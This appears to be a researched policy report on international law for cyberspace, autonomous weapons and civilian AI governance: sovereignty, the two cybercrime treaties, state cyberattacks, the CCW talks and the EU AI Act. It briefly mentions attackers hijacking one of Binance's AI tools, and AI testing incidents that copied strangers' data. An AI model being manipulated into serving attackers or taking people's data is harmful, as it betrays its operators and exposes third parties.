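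The objecting states broke no rule, but the same rules encourage states to use objections "judiciously", and blocking more than half of the applicants is hard to reconcile with that. The objections hurt smaller delegations, which rely on meetings like these for technical advice, while rich governments can consult their own companies and universities. Blocked organisations can still send written comments. More than thirty organisations and experts, including Microsoft, argued in Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026) that objections don't apply to the thematic groups. Some governments disagree and want the same admission rules everywhere.

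### Can a cyber operation violate sovereignty?

Sovereignty is a state's authority over its own territory. A state that sends police officers into another without permission violates the other's sovereignty, even if the officers harm nobody. Governments disagree about whether breaking into a computer in another state also violates its sovereignty when the intrusion causes no harm.

The United Kingdom has said since 2018 that sovereignty is a general principle, not a separate rule that a state can break through cyber operations. On this view, a hostile operation short of force is unlawful mainly when it amounts to prohibited intervention, which means coercing another state in matters it has the right to decide for itself. France, Germany and the Netherlands hold that sovereignty is a rule in its own right, although they don't all agree on what violates it. The African Union's common position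 of 2024 is among the strictest, treating any unauthorised access by one state to systems on another's territory as unlawful. In July 2026 Costa Rica suggested asking whether an operation caused physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with inherently governmental functions, a test that many governments could probably accept.

If a foreign intelligence service copied a health ministry's patient records without disrupting any systems, the African Union would call this a violation, Costa Rica's test probably would not cover it, and Britain would see no breach of sovereignty. If the service also shut down the hospitals' booking system for a week, France and Germany would very likely see a violation. Britain would ask whether the operation was coercive. Britain has said that disrupting essential medical services can be coercive, but New Zealand told the July plenary that the threshold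 for coercion remains less settled than the rule itself.

A state may take countermeasures only in response to an unlawful act, so its options after a cyberattack depend partly on how broadly sovereignty is read. A broad reading gives it more lawful ways to respond, but also makes more of its own spying unlawful. Governments with large intelligence services therefore have a reason to prefer a narrow reading, or to avoid taking a position.

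Most governments have not published their own position on international law in cyberspace. Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, an article for UNIDIR, counts only 37 states that had done so by October 2026, fewer than one in five UN members. The *EU Statement* (2026), which the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) published in July, puts the number at over 100 because it also includes states covered by a collective text, such as the African Union's.

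Governments often stay silent because they have too few staff. Kiribati sent three people to the July plenary, including the official who would draft its legal position and who was also responsible for everything else. If only the better-staffed governments speak, their views may shape customary law more than their number justifies. Brazil resists this, arguing that a government's failure to protest against an act or a legal view doesn't mean it agrees.

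### Russia's case for a treaty

Russia wants to make the norms binding. Its delegate told the plenary that states can observe voluntary rules but can "implement" only treaty obligations. The delegate also said that the technical peculiarities of cyberspace prevent existing law from applying automatically and in full. Russia has submitted an outline for a UN convention on international information security, and China called the outline a very good basis for discussion.

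Iran argued that states would not have needed to negotiate the new UN cybercrime convention if existing law were enough. Cuba said that accusations are open to manipulation because no impartial body exists to determine where an attack came from.

The EU replied that international law is already "fit for purpose", and South Korea said it provides a sufficient legal foundation. Ireland was more cautious, saying that states' shared understanding of the law may have gaps, but that significant gaps in the law itself are not evident. France said that the keenest advocates of a new treaty were trampling on existing law, and cited Russia's war against Ukraine.

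Many governments belong to neither camp. In the UN transcript of the debate, Kiribati asked for patience, saying that three years of negotiating the cybercrime convention had taken nearly all its delegation's capacity without making its networks at home any safer. Malawi said the biggest gap was between legal consensus and implementation. Brazil saw no contradiction between applying existing law now and writing specific obligations later.

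The EU's argument supports a weaker conclusion than the EU draws. The growing number of national positions shows that governments take the law seriously, but some governments disagree on whether an intrusion violates sovereignty at all. An injured state can't rely on a rule whose existence the other side denies, and a treaty could in principle settle that disagreement.

A bigger problem with the Russian proposal is that making a norm binding doesn't help anyone find out who broke it, and Russia is reluctant to allow checks that might. In the same speech, its delegate rejected any requirement for states to report to one another on how they carry out the norms. He also asked for a rule requiring any state that accuses another to provide evidence. Asking for evidence is reasonable, but governments often learn who attacked them from secret sources they won't reveal. Without an independent way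 to investigate, such a rule would protect attackers more than victims. A binding rule may also fail to prevent attacks, as the UN Charter's ban on the use of force failed to prevent the invasion of Ukraine.

### The two cybercrime treaties

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the Convention on Cybercrime for signature in Budapest in 2001. The convention has about eighty parties, including the United States and Japan, but Russia and China have not joined. Russia objects in particular to a clause that lets investigators obtain data stored in another country without asking that country's government, if a person entitled to disclose the data consents.

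The Budapest Convention requires its parties to criminalise unauthorised access to computers, interception of data, damage to data or systems, and trade in the tools for committing these crimes. It also covers computer fraud and forgery, child sexual abuse material and large-scale copyright infringement. Each party's police must be able to order a company to preserve data before it disappears, and then to hand it over. When investigators need evidence from abroad, they can use a 24-hour network of contact points and then make a formal request for legal assistance.

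The General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, after negotiations that Russia initiated. It repeats most of the Budapest offences and adds the grooming of children, the sharing of intimate images without consent and the laundering of the proceeds. It goes further on evidence, requiring parties to help one another obtain electronic evidence of any "serious crime", even if the suspect used a computer only to send a message. A serious crime is any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

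The convention opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, and according to Russia, 78 countries had signed it by July 2026. The United States did not sign at the ceremony. The convention takes effect only ninety days after the fortieth ratification. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) described it in late November as still untested.

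Human rights groups and technology companies object that the convention's definition of "serious crime" depends on national law. In some countries, insulting the ruler or having a same-sex relationship carries four years in prison. A government could therefore use the convention to ask another government for a critic's emails. Security researchers, who break into systems to find flaws, also fear prosecution because the convention doesn't clearly exempt them.

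Defenders of the convention answer that a state may refuse to help if it has substantial grounds to believe that the request is meant to punish someone for their political opinions, religion, sex or ethnic origin. It may also refuse if the conduct is not a crime under its own law. Another clause bars any reading of the convention that would permit the suppression of human rights. Iran tried to have this clause deleted during the negotiations and lost the vote.

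These safeguards should protect a dissident whose data is in a country that wants to protect dissidents. They don't help much when both governments punish the same opinions, because the convention permits them to refuse to cooperate but does not require it. Those governments could cooperate without a UN treaty, but the convention would give them a standard procedure and make their cooperation look more respectable.

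Some governments already want to extend the convention. Negotiators are discussing a supplementary protocol, and China has proposed that it criminalise intentionally spreading false information with AI. Russia's draft covers extremism, public disorder and offences involving historical content, along with a catch-all for other harmful acts committed through computers. The EU, Norway, New Zealand and the UK have asked for proof that existing instruments leave a gap before anyone adds offences. They have the better argument, since fraud is already a crime whether or not the fraudster uses AI. States also have not agreed on rules for admitting outside groups to the convention's conferences. Anjum and Abdalla report that an attempt to do so in January 2026 failed.

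Police cooperation has produced results where the governments involved wanted to find the criminals. For example, Interpol reported in 2026 that a crackdown in Africa had led to 1,462 arrests and recovered more than $105 million. But when a government employs or shelters the hackers, a request for evidence goes to the authorities with the most reason to ignore it.

### What happened when states attacked

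On 23 December 2015, the General Assembly called on states to be guided by that year's cyber norms. On the same day, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. They had stolen staff passwords at three regional electricity companies and used the companies' own control systems to open circuit breakers at dozens of substations. They also flooded a call centre with calls so that customers couldn't report the blackout. Engineers restored power within about six hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand.

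The norm against damaging critical infrastructure fits this attack closely. Ukraine blamed Russia within days, but its allies took much longer to act. The EU imposed sanctions on a unit of Russian military intelligence, the GRU, in July 2020, and the United States charged six of its officers that October. Russia denied involvement. By 2020, according to the US indictment, the unit had also blacked out part of Kyiv in December 2016 and released NotPetya in 2017, which caused billions of dollars in damage worldwide. The security company Mandiant linked the unit to another Ukrainian power cut in October 2022, during a wave of missile strikes. Neither the norm nor the sanctions appear to have changed the unit's behaviour.

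The response to an attack on Albania was much faster. In July 2022 hackers disabled the websites and online services of the Albanian government, which had recently moved most of its dealings with citizens online. Albania, which hosts an exiled Iranian opposition group, blamed Iran after an investigation with Microsoft and the FBI. In September it broke off diplomatic relations and gave Iran's diplomats 24 hours to leave. The United States backed the finding, said that Iran had disregarded the norm on critical infrastructure, and then imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry. Iran denied responsibility. Within days of the expulsions, another attack hit Albania's border computer system.

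The norm gave the United States an agreed standard for condemning the attack, and Iran could not easily call such attacks acceptable because it had joined the consensus on the norms. But Iran did not have to answer the accusation before any impartial body, and the penalties came from Albania and its allies, not from the UN.

The Binance theft of October 2026 fits the norms less well. Hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange. *The Record*, a cybersecurity news site, reported in November that the FBI blamed a group of North Korean state hackers it calls TraderTraitor. After its own investigation, Binance described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of its AI tools.

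None of the eleven norms prohibits governments from stealing. The norm on critical infrastructure applies only if the attack damages the infrastructure or impairs a service to the public, and few governments would list a cryptocurrency exchange as critical. The norm on misuse of territory concerns attacks by someone other than the government. Under another norm, states should cooperate against criminal uses of technology, but this is little help when the suspect is a state. Under general international law, the theft would be attributable to North Korea if its agents carried it out, but a claimant would still have to identify the obligation that North Korea breached. The cybercrime treaties cover computer fraud, but they would require North Korea to investigate itself.

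An earlier accusation did not stop the same group from stealing again. When the exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion in February 2025, the FBI named the group within days, published the addresses of accounts holding the stolen money and asked other companies to block them. Twenty months later the hackers stole about four times as much. The UN had also become less able to respond, because in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of a panel of experts that investigated North Korean cyber thefts as part of the Security Council's work on sanctions.

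### Measuring compliance

Three cases cannot show how often the norms work, because an attack that a government decides not to launch leaves no trace. No UN body audits compliance either. Governments can describe their own efforts, as the EU did before the July plenary, but they are unlikely to list their own violations.

In *The dynamics of cyber conflict between rival antagonists* (2014), Valeriano and Maness looked at 126 pairs of rival states between 2001 and 2011 and found cyber conflict in only 20. Most of the incidents were minor. Their data leave out operations that stayed secret, but they suggest that states were fairly restrained before the 2015 norms. Fear of retaliation or the low military value of many cyberattacks could explain this just as well as any rule, so restraint after 2015 isn't by itself evidence that the norms work.

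The best measured test is of a different promise, the September 2015 agreement between the United States and China not to steal trade secrets through hacking for commercial advantage. The security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China. It reported in *Red Line Drawn* (2016) that the number of networks they were breaking into had fallen from dozens a month in 2013 to fewer than ten by the spring of 2016. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye attributed it to several causes, including reforms in the Chinese military, public exposure of the hackers and American legal action. The United States had charged five Chinese officers in May 2014 and was threatening sanctions when the two presidents met. By December 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

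Pressure from the United States probably influenced China more than the text of the promise did, though the promise let China change course without admitting anything. Russia and North Korea have also faced charges and sanctions, but they kept attacking. They were already under heavy sanctions for other reasons, so they had less to lose from further penalties than China, which risked losing trade with the United States.

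## Can the law of war and the weapons convention govern autonomous weapons?

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. No treaty deals specifically with these weapons. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of war, applies to every weapon, and even the governments most opposed to new rules accept that it covers these. But applying IHL requires judgment before and during an attack, and governments have argued in Geneva since 2013 about how much of that judgment a person must keep. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 parties add separate protocols on particular weapons. A protocol adopted in 1995 banned blinding lasers before armies had used them.

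### What armies already use

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines autonomous weapons broadly enough to include old technology. A landmine is a crude example, because the victim's weight sets it off. Warships carry guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, and some loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target and then crash into it) can also attack automatically.

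According to the ICRC, militaries typically use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where there are no civilians. Nearly all of these weapons, except mines, have a human supervisor who can intervene. But the ICRC sees militaries loosening these limits as they adopt swarms and AI targeting.

There is less evidence about drones that search for their own targets. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used a Turkish-made drone, the Kargu-2, that could attack without a data link to its operator, but the panel did not establish that it had killed anyone in this way. In Ukraine, many drones steer themselves over the last stretch after an operator has picked the target, but the ICRC does not count these as autonomous. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, cites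 activists who say that drones able to strike independently have been deployed in a few conflicts but not widely. These accounts are hard to check because the same drone may have both a manual and an autonomous mode, and its wreckage seldom shows which was in use.

### The rules for an attack, applied to one drone

Suppose an army wants to destroy enemy supply trucks. Engineers have trained a drone's image-recognition model on pictures of military trucks, mostly taken in summer on open farmland. In January a commander sends the drone over a snow-covered town where traders drive old army trucks. Jamming has cut the radio link. For an hour the drone will circle and dive at whatever the model classifies as a military truck.

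The first rule is distinction, which allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a military objective is an object that contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. A tank is a military objective by nature. A trader's truck becomes one by use while it carries ammunition for the army. It usually stops being one when it goes back to carrying vegetables, but the drone's camera can't see what the truck is carrying.

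A good test score doesn't solve this. Suppose the model recognises 95 per cent of military trucks and mistakes 2 per cent of civilian vehicles for them. On a supply road with fifty military trucks and ten civilian vehicles, it would pick out about 48 military trucks and almost never a civilian vehicle. In a town with ten military trucks and 490 civilian vehicles, it would pick out nine or ten of each. About half of its targets would be civilian, even though its error rates were the same as in testing. Snow adds a further problem because nobody has measured the error rates in those conditions. Such models can also assign high confidence to images unlike any in their training data, so allowing the drone to strike only when the model's confidence is high may not help.

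The commander makes the judgment about distinction before launch, for a type of vehicle in an area, without having seen the vehicle that the drone will hit. The engineers who set the confidence threshold also influence the result, and they know nothing about this town. The ICRC reads the law as requiring a commander to be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. No commander could be satisfied of that here, so existing law already forbids this attack.

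Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The law provides no formula for comparing the two, and the advantage can change quickly. Destroying a fuel truck, for example, matters more the night before an offensive than the day after. If a bus stopped beside the truck, a pilot could wait for it to leave. An autonomous drone would have to detect the bus and also assess the military value of destroying the truck, which its model does not represent. The commander therefore has to judge proportionality in advance for all the situations that could reasonably arise during the drone's mission.

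Finally, the attacker must take precautions, including doing everything feasible to check that the target is military, and cancelling the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. With the radio link down, the commander has no way to learn this. Although the law requires only feasible precautions, the commander chose a weapon that nobody could recall, and could have limited it to a smaller area, or to ten minutes instead of an hour. Jamming is one of the main reasons armies want autonomous drones, so the drones are most useful where a person is least able to call off a strike.

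### Reviewing new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Lawyers and engineers in a defence ministry make this judgment. They might approve a drone for use in open country but not in towns, and that restriction would work as long as the commander knew about it and obeyed it.

The state that wants the weapon conducts the review itself and does not have to publish the result, and no outside body checks it. The United States, India, Israel and Türkiye are not parties to the protocol, although the United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. When the CCW's experts finished their report on 4 September 2026, Türkiye stated that it would conduct reviews only in line with its own obligations, according to the United Nations transcript.

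Software makes reviews harder because it changes. If the engineers retrained the drone on pictures of snow, it would be unclear whether they had made a new weapon that needed a new review. France and the United States, which disagree about much else in these talks, both said the experts had left the question of reviewing modified systems unresolved.

### Humanity and human dignity

In cases that no treaty addresses, the Martens clause keeps people under the protection of the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. The clause is named after a Russian delegate to the 1899 Hague peace conference and now appears in the Geneva Conventions and Additional Protocol I. On a modest reading, it means only that a weapon isn't lawful merely because no treaty bans it. A more ambitious reading would make a weapon unlawful solely because it offends public conscience.

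Few military powers accept the ambitious reading of the clause, and no institution is responsible for determining what the public conscience is. Campaigners can cite opinion polls and UN votes, but a government that wants the weapon can dispute them. The clause is more useful as a reason to write a treaty than as a substitute for one.

The main ethical objection to autonomous weapons, based on human dignity, is that a machine can kill someone for matching a profile without anyone considering whether that particular person should be killed. The ICRC (2026) describes this as effectively delegating life-and-death decisions to machines. A soldier can notice that someone is surrendering, or simply decide not to shoot.

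Critics of the dignity argument reply that artillery also kills people whom no one has considered individually, and that a frightened nineteen-year-old soldier at a checkpoint may judge people badly. If an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians, they argue, insisting on a human decision would cause more deaths to uphold a principle that the victims might not have shared. This objection is serious, but it depends on whether these weapons do kill fewer civilians, and armies keep most of the relevant data secret. An artillery officer also chooses where and when to strike, which the user of an autonomous weapon may not. The dignity argument is much stronger against weapons that target people than against guns that shoot down missiles.

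### Who is accountable

Attributing a strike to a state is fairly easy, because armed forces are organs of the state. But the state is not legally responsible for every mistake. If its forces took all feasible precautions and reasonably believed the target was military, hitting the wrong truck may not breach the law of war.

Individual guilt is harder to establish because a war crime generally requires intent or knowledge. The drone's commander may honestly have trusted the test results, and the engineers never decided to attack anyone. IHL places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines. Supporters of new rules say this leaves an accountability gap, as Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the expert talks, told reporters in March 2026 (ThePrint).

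Sceptics answer that human mistakes also leave nobody criminally responsible. In 2015 an American aircraft crew attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, that it had mistaken for a building held by the Taliban, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined sixteen people but charged nobody with a war crime. This gap in accountability existed before autonomous weapons, but they probably widen it, because they divide one decision among a commander, a reviewer and a software team, each of whom can reasonably blame the others. Requiring a named officer to approve the area, duration and type of target for each use would narrow the gap, and states could adopt that rule without settling whether machines can be moral agents.

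### Is existing law enough?

Russia thinks existing law can govern autonomous weapons. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, the Russian delegate agrees that international humanitarian law fully applies and that humans must control the weapons. But he sees no convincing argument for new prohibitions and would let each state decide what form that control takes. He adds that the weapons can significantly reduce harm in war.

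The United States prefers voluntary rules. In a working paper of 4 November, it argued that governments can apply a non-binding text without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology changes. It also argued that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. An article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), describes this paper and a rival one from Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. The seven states want to negotiate a new CCW protocol without another round of discussion first, and to deal with the remaining disagreements during the negotiations.

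The ICRC has the most detailed proposal. It would prohibit autonomous weapons whose behaviour users cannot sufficiently understand and predict, and any designed or used to target people. It would restrict the others by type of target, duration, area and situation, and require effective human supervision. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also recommends allowing attacks only on objects that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships, because other objects can stop being military objectives before the weapon strikes, as when a bus that carried soldiers returns to civilian use. Separately, the ICRC would allow the weapons only where no civilians are present, which would rule out their use in the snow-covered town.

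Russia is right that existing law already applies to autonomous weapons. But the law relies heavily on commanders, who must foresee every strike even though there is no agreed limit on where or how long a weapon may operate. Two governments can also agree that humans must keep control when one means that a person must approve each target and the other means that a person must approve the mission plan. The proposed ban on autonomous anti-personnel weapons would go beyond existing international humanitarian law, and governments that think such weapons could be used lawfully have a substantive disagreement with the ICRC about it.

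The proposed timetables weaken the American argument about speed. The United States proposed finishing a first version of its voluntary text by the end of 2029, while the seven states wanted a draft protocol in 2027. The protocol would still have needed ratifications before it bound any state.

### The Geneva talks, 2013 to September 2026

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. They held informal meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, the first of which is that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons. They did not tell the group to formulate the elements of an instrument until 2023, and the phrase "without prejudging its nature" left open whether that instrument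 would be a treaty.

The group met formally for thirty days between 2024 and 2026. In den Bosch introduced a draft text at its second session in 2024, and the experts worked from it until they finished. The July 2026 version was fairly demanding. According to the ICRC, it prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects users could not anticipate and limit as IHL requires. It also called for testing in realistic and variable environments, and for weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Earlier drafts had included a limit to military objectives by nature, but that had already been removed.

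The group adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September. It contains the first agreed description of a lethal autonomous weapon, which In den Bosch explained to delegates. The description is based on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. It covers weapons that pick their targets from a category, but not those used against a specific target or group of targets chosen by the people carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation they have identified. The drone over the town would count as autonomous because "military trucks" is a category. It probably would not count if the commander had found one convoy and sent the drone after it.

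Under the agreed text, states should operate these weapons within a responsible chain of human command. They should set suitable limits on the types of target and on where and how long the weapons operate, and be able to deactivate them where feasible. Under the text, states should also take measures against biased data and automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust a machine's output too much, and they cannot transfer responsibility to a machine.

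Delegations gave up a lot to reach consensus. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. According to the ICRC, the experts agreed on general principles of IHL but not on the content of prohibitions and restrictions, and the final text omitted a ban on unpredictable weapons despite wide support for one. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new obligations and should not become a step towards a binding instrument. Still, the text describes a category of weapon and lists agreed controls, which is more than the talks had produced in the previous decade, and Russia and the United States both accepted it.

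### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's members hold a review conference every five years, and the seventh met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, but In den Bosch had said in March that this deadline would realistically be missed. The members still had to decide whether to begin negotiating an agreement.

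| Proposal | Text to be produced | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Compromise circulated at the conference | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Decision adopted | Text with its legal status left open | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

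The conference endorsed the expert group's elements and told the group to turn them into a full text over two years. The decision does not use the word "negotiate". The group must set out how international humanitarian law applies and how to implement it, and consider whether the law needs to be codified and developed. It must then recommend whether members should adopt the result as a binding protocol. The group works by consensus, so one government can block that recommendation. It next meets on 1 March 2027.

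Members also failed to agree on an agenda or rules of procedure, and could not formally review how the convention and its protocols were working. Rules of procedure normally settle, among other things, whether observers such as the ICRC and campaign groups may attend and speak. The final document does not name the objectors or give their reasons, though Jurist, a legal news service, reports that Russia raised procedural objections.

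Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the outcome a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. Both views have merit, because the experts must now write an instrument instead of only listing its elements, but the governments that oppose a binding one have made no concessions.

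Support for a treaty has grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states made a joint statement in the expert group (Reaching Critical Will, *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details*, 2025). By August 2026, more than seventy states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft text, 66 of them CCW members, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Midway through the conference, the coalition put the total at 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes this figure as covering states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one, so some of the 98 may be open to talks without yet supporting a treaty.

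Under the consensus rule, 98 supporters cannot override a single objection. Defenders of the rule say this is its purpose. Japan has argued that rules are effective only if the states with the advanced technology join. A protocol without China, Russia and North Korea would restrain Japan but not these neighbours. This argument is persuasive about military balance but less so about IHL, which already binds armies even when their enemies violate it. Panama suggested looking at Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of members call a conference on a new protocol, although that conference would face the same pressure for consensus. Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as the states that banned landmines did.

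### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. It adopted another a year later by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The second resolution led to talks in New York in 2025 that were open to every UN member, including those outside the CCW.

On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to approve a draft resolution calling on the CCW's members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against it, and China abstained. The United States had voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions. These votes cannot oblige anyone to negotiate, and many governments that voted yes are unlikely ever to build such weapons, but the votes make it hard to dismiss the demand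 for a treaty as a fringe view.

### Political declarations on military AI

Some governments have made voluntary commitments that also cover military uses of AI other than weapons, such as software that recommends targets to a human officer. The United States launched a political declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy in 2023. States that endorse it agree to carry out legal reviews, test systems for their intended uses, train the people who use them and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. By late 2024 nearly sixty states had endorsed it, most of them American allies and partners, but China and Russia had not.

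A separate series of summits, REAIM, began in The Hague in February 2023, where about sixty states, including the United States and China, backed a general call to action. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, about the same number endorsed a more specific blueprint, but China declined. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China did.

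## What can today's international AI bodies require of states and companies?

Most international bodies that deal with civilian AI cannot require anything of states or companies. One treaty would bind governments, but it is not yet in force. The EU's AI Act already binds companies, including foreign ones that sell in Europe, but it is a regional law on which other governments had no vote. The other bodies publish principles, collect safety reports that companies write about themselves, run voluntary tests, give scientific advice or hold meetings.

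| Body or instrument | Who takes part | What it can require | If someone ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories, one of which has ratified | Nothing until it enters into force | Questions from other parties, once it is in force |
| EU AI Act | Any company that places AI on the EU market | Documents, tests and incident reports, depending on the system | Fines or removal from the market |
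| UNESCO Recommendation | UNESCO's members | Progress reports by governments | No penalty |
| OECD principles | Nearly fifty governments | Nothing | Criticism from other members |
| G7 Hiroshima process and summit pledges | Companies that volunteer | Nothing | Bad publicity |
| AI safety institutes | Ten founding members of their network | Nothing, except in the EU | Depends on national law |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members | Nothing | No penalty |

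### A treaty with one ratification

The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation behind the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Governments that join must ensure that AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess the risks of AI systems, tell people when they are dealing with a machine if the context calls for it, and give anyone whose rights a system seriously affects enough information to challenge the result. They must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

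Each government mostly chooses its own means of doing this. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly found the provisions general and abstract, and attributed this to the variety of legal traditions the drafters had to accommodate. Enforcement is also light. Each party reports to the others within two years of joining and periodically after that, and parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. No court hears complaints under the convention, although people in most European countries can go to the European Court of Human Rights if a government's use of AI violates the European Convention on Human Rights.

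Governments don't have to apply the AI convention to activities that protect their national security, and national defence is outside it altogether. The legal blog post *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Opinio Juris, 2024) describes the security clause as a blanket exemption that applies regardless of who does the work. A private company's surveillance software for an intelligence agency could therefore fall outside the convention. Under the clause, such work is still expected to comply with international law, including human rights law, but this adds no new duty because that law already bound these governments.

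The convention also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exemption might not have covered the AI testing incidents of 2026, since copying strangers' data can interfere with their privacy.

Negotiators argued for a long time about private companies. Under their compromise, governments must apply the convention's duties to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a government can either apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures" against the risks, as the European Commission (2025) explained when it proposed that the EU ratify. Norway has declared that it will apply the duties to companies, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. A government could choose very weak measures and still claim to comply.

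The first worldwide treaty on AI that any state could join was not yet binding on anyone in October 2026, more than two years after its signing ceremony. That month the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories to the treaty, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, but not China or Russia. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, according to the news site Eunews. Because the EU is not a member, the treaty still needs four more ratifications, including at least three from members.

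### The EU AI Act and foreign companies

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies directly, without national parliaments having to pass their own laws. It applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines*. A Californian developer has to comply if it sells access to its model in Lyon, but generally not if it sells only to Americans.

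The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. It sets stricter duties for models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their developers must also test them for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

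The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. The Act as adopted in 2024 also lets the Commission fine these developers from August 2026, by up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No other body in the civilian framework has comparable power over a foreign company.

The Act takes effect in stages, and in July 2026 the EU postponed several of them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. The main dates are now:

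- 2 February 2025: bans on certain practices, such as social scoring.
- 2 August 2025: duties for developers of general-purpose models.
- 2 August 2026: transparency rules, for example on telling people that they are talking to a chatbot.
- 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026: duties for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants.
- 2 August 2028: duties for high-risk AI built into products that already have safety rules, such as toys.
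- 31 December 2030: compliance by AI components of certain large EU databases, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

The law firm CMS attributes the postponement to late standards and guidance and to national authorities that were slow to start work. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the same amendment adds prohibited practices and expands the AI Office's enforcement role. The EU has shown that it can change its AI law within a year, which no treaty body in this field has done, but it used this ability mainly to give companies more time.

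The Act does not cover military, defence or national security uses, and it leaves out most research and testing before release. Companies can also stay out of the EU market. In 2024 Meta cited unpredictable regulation when it withheld from Europe a model that handled images as well as text. Few large developers are likely to give up a market of about 450 million people entirely, but they may release products there later than elsewhere.

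In 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that shows developers how to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. Meta must still obey the Act and can choose only how to show that it does. No such law binds companies that reject purely international codes.

### Ethical standards from UNESCO and the OECD

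All 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN organisation for education, science and culture, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. Under the Recommendation, governments should assess the ethical impact of AI systems, protect privacy, and make sure that a person or an organisation remains responsible for what a system does. AI should also not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. Governments have to bring UNESCO recommendations to the attention of their national authorities and report on progress, but they don't have to follow the recommendations.

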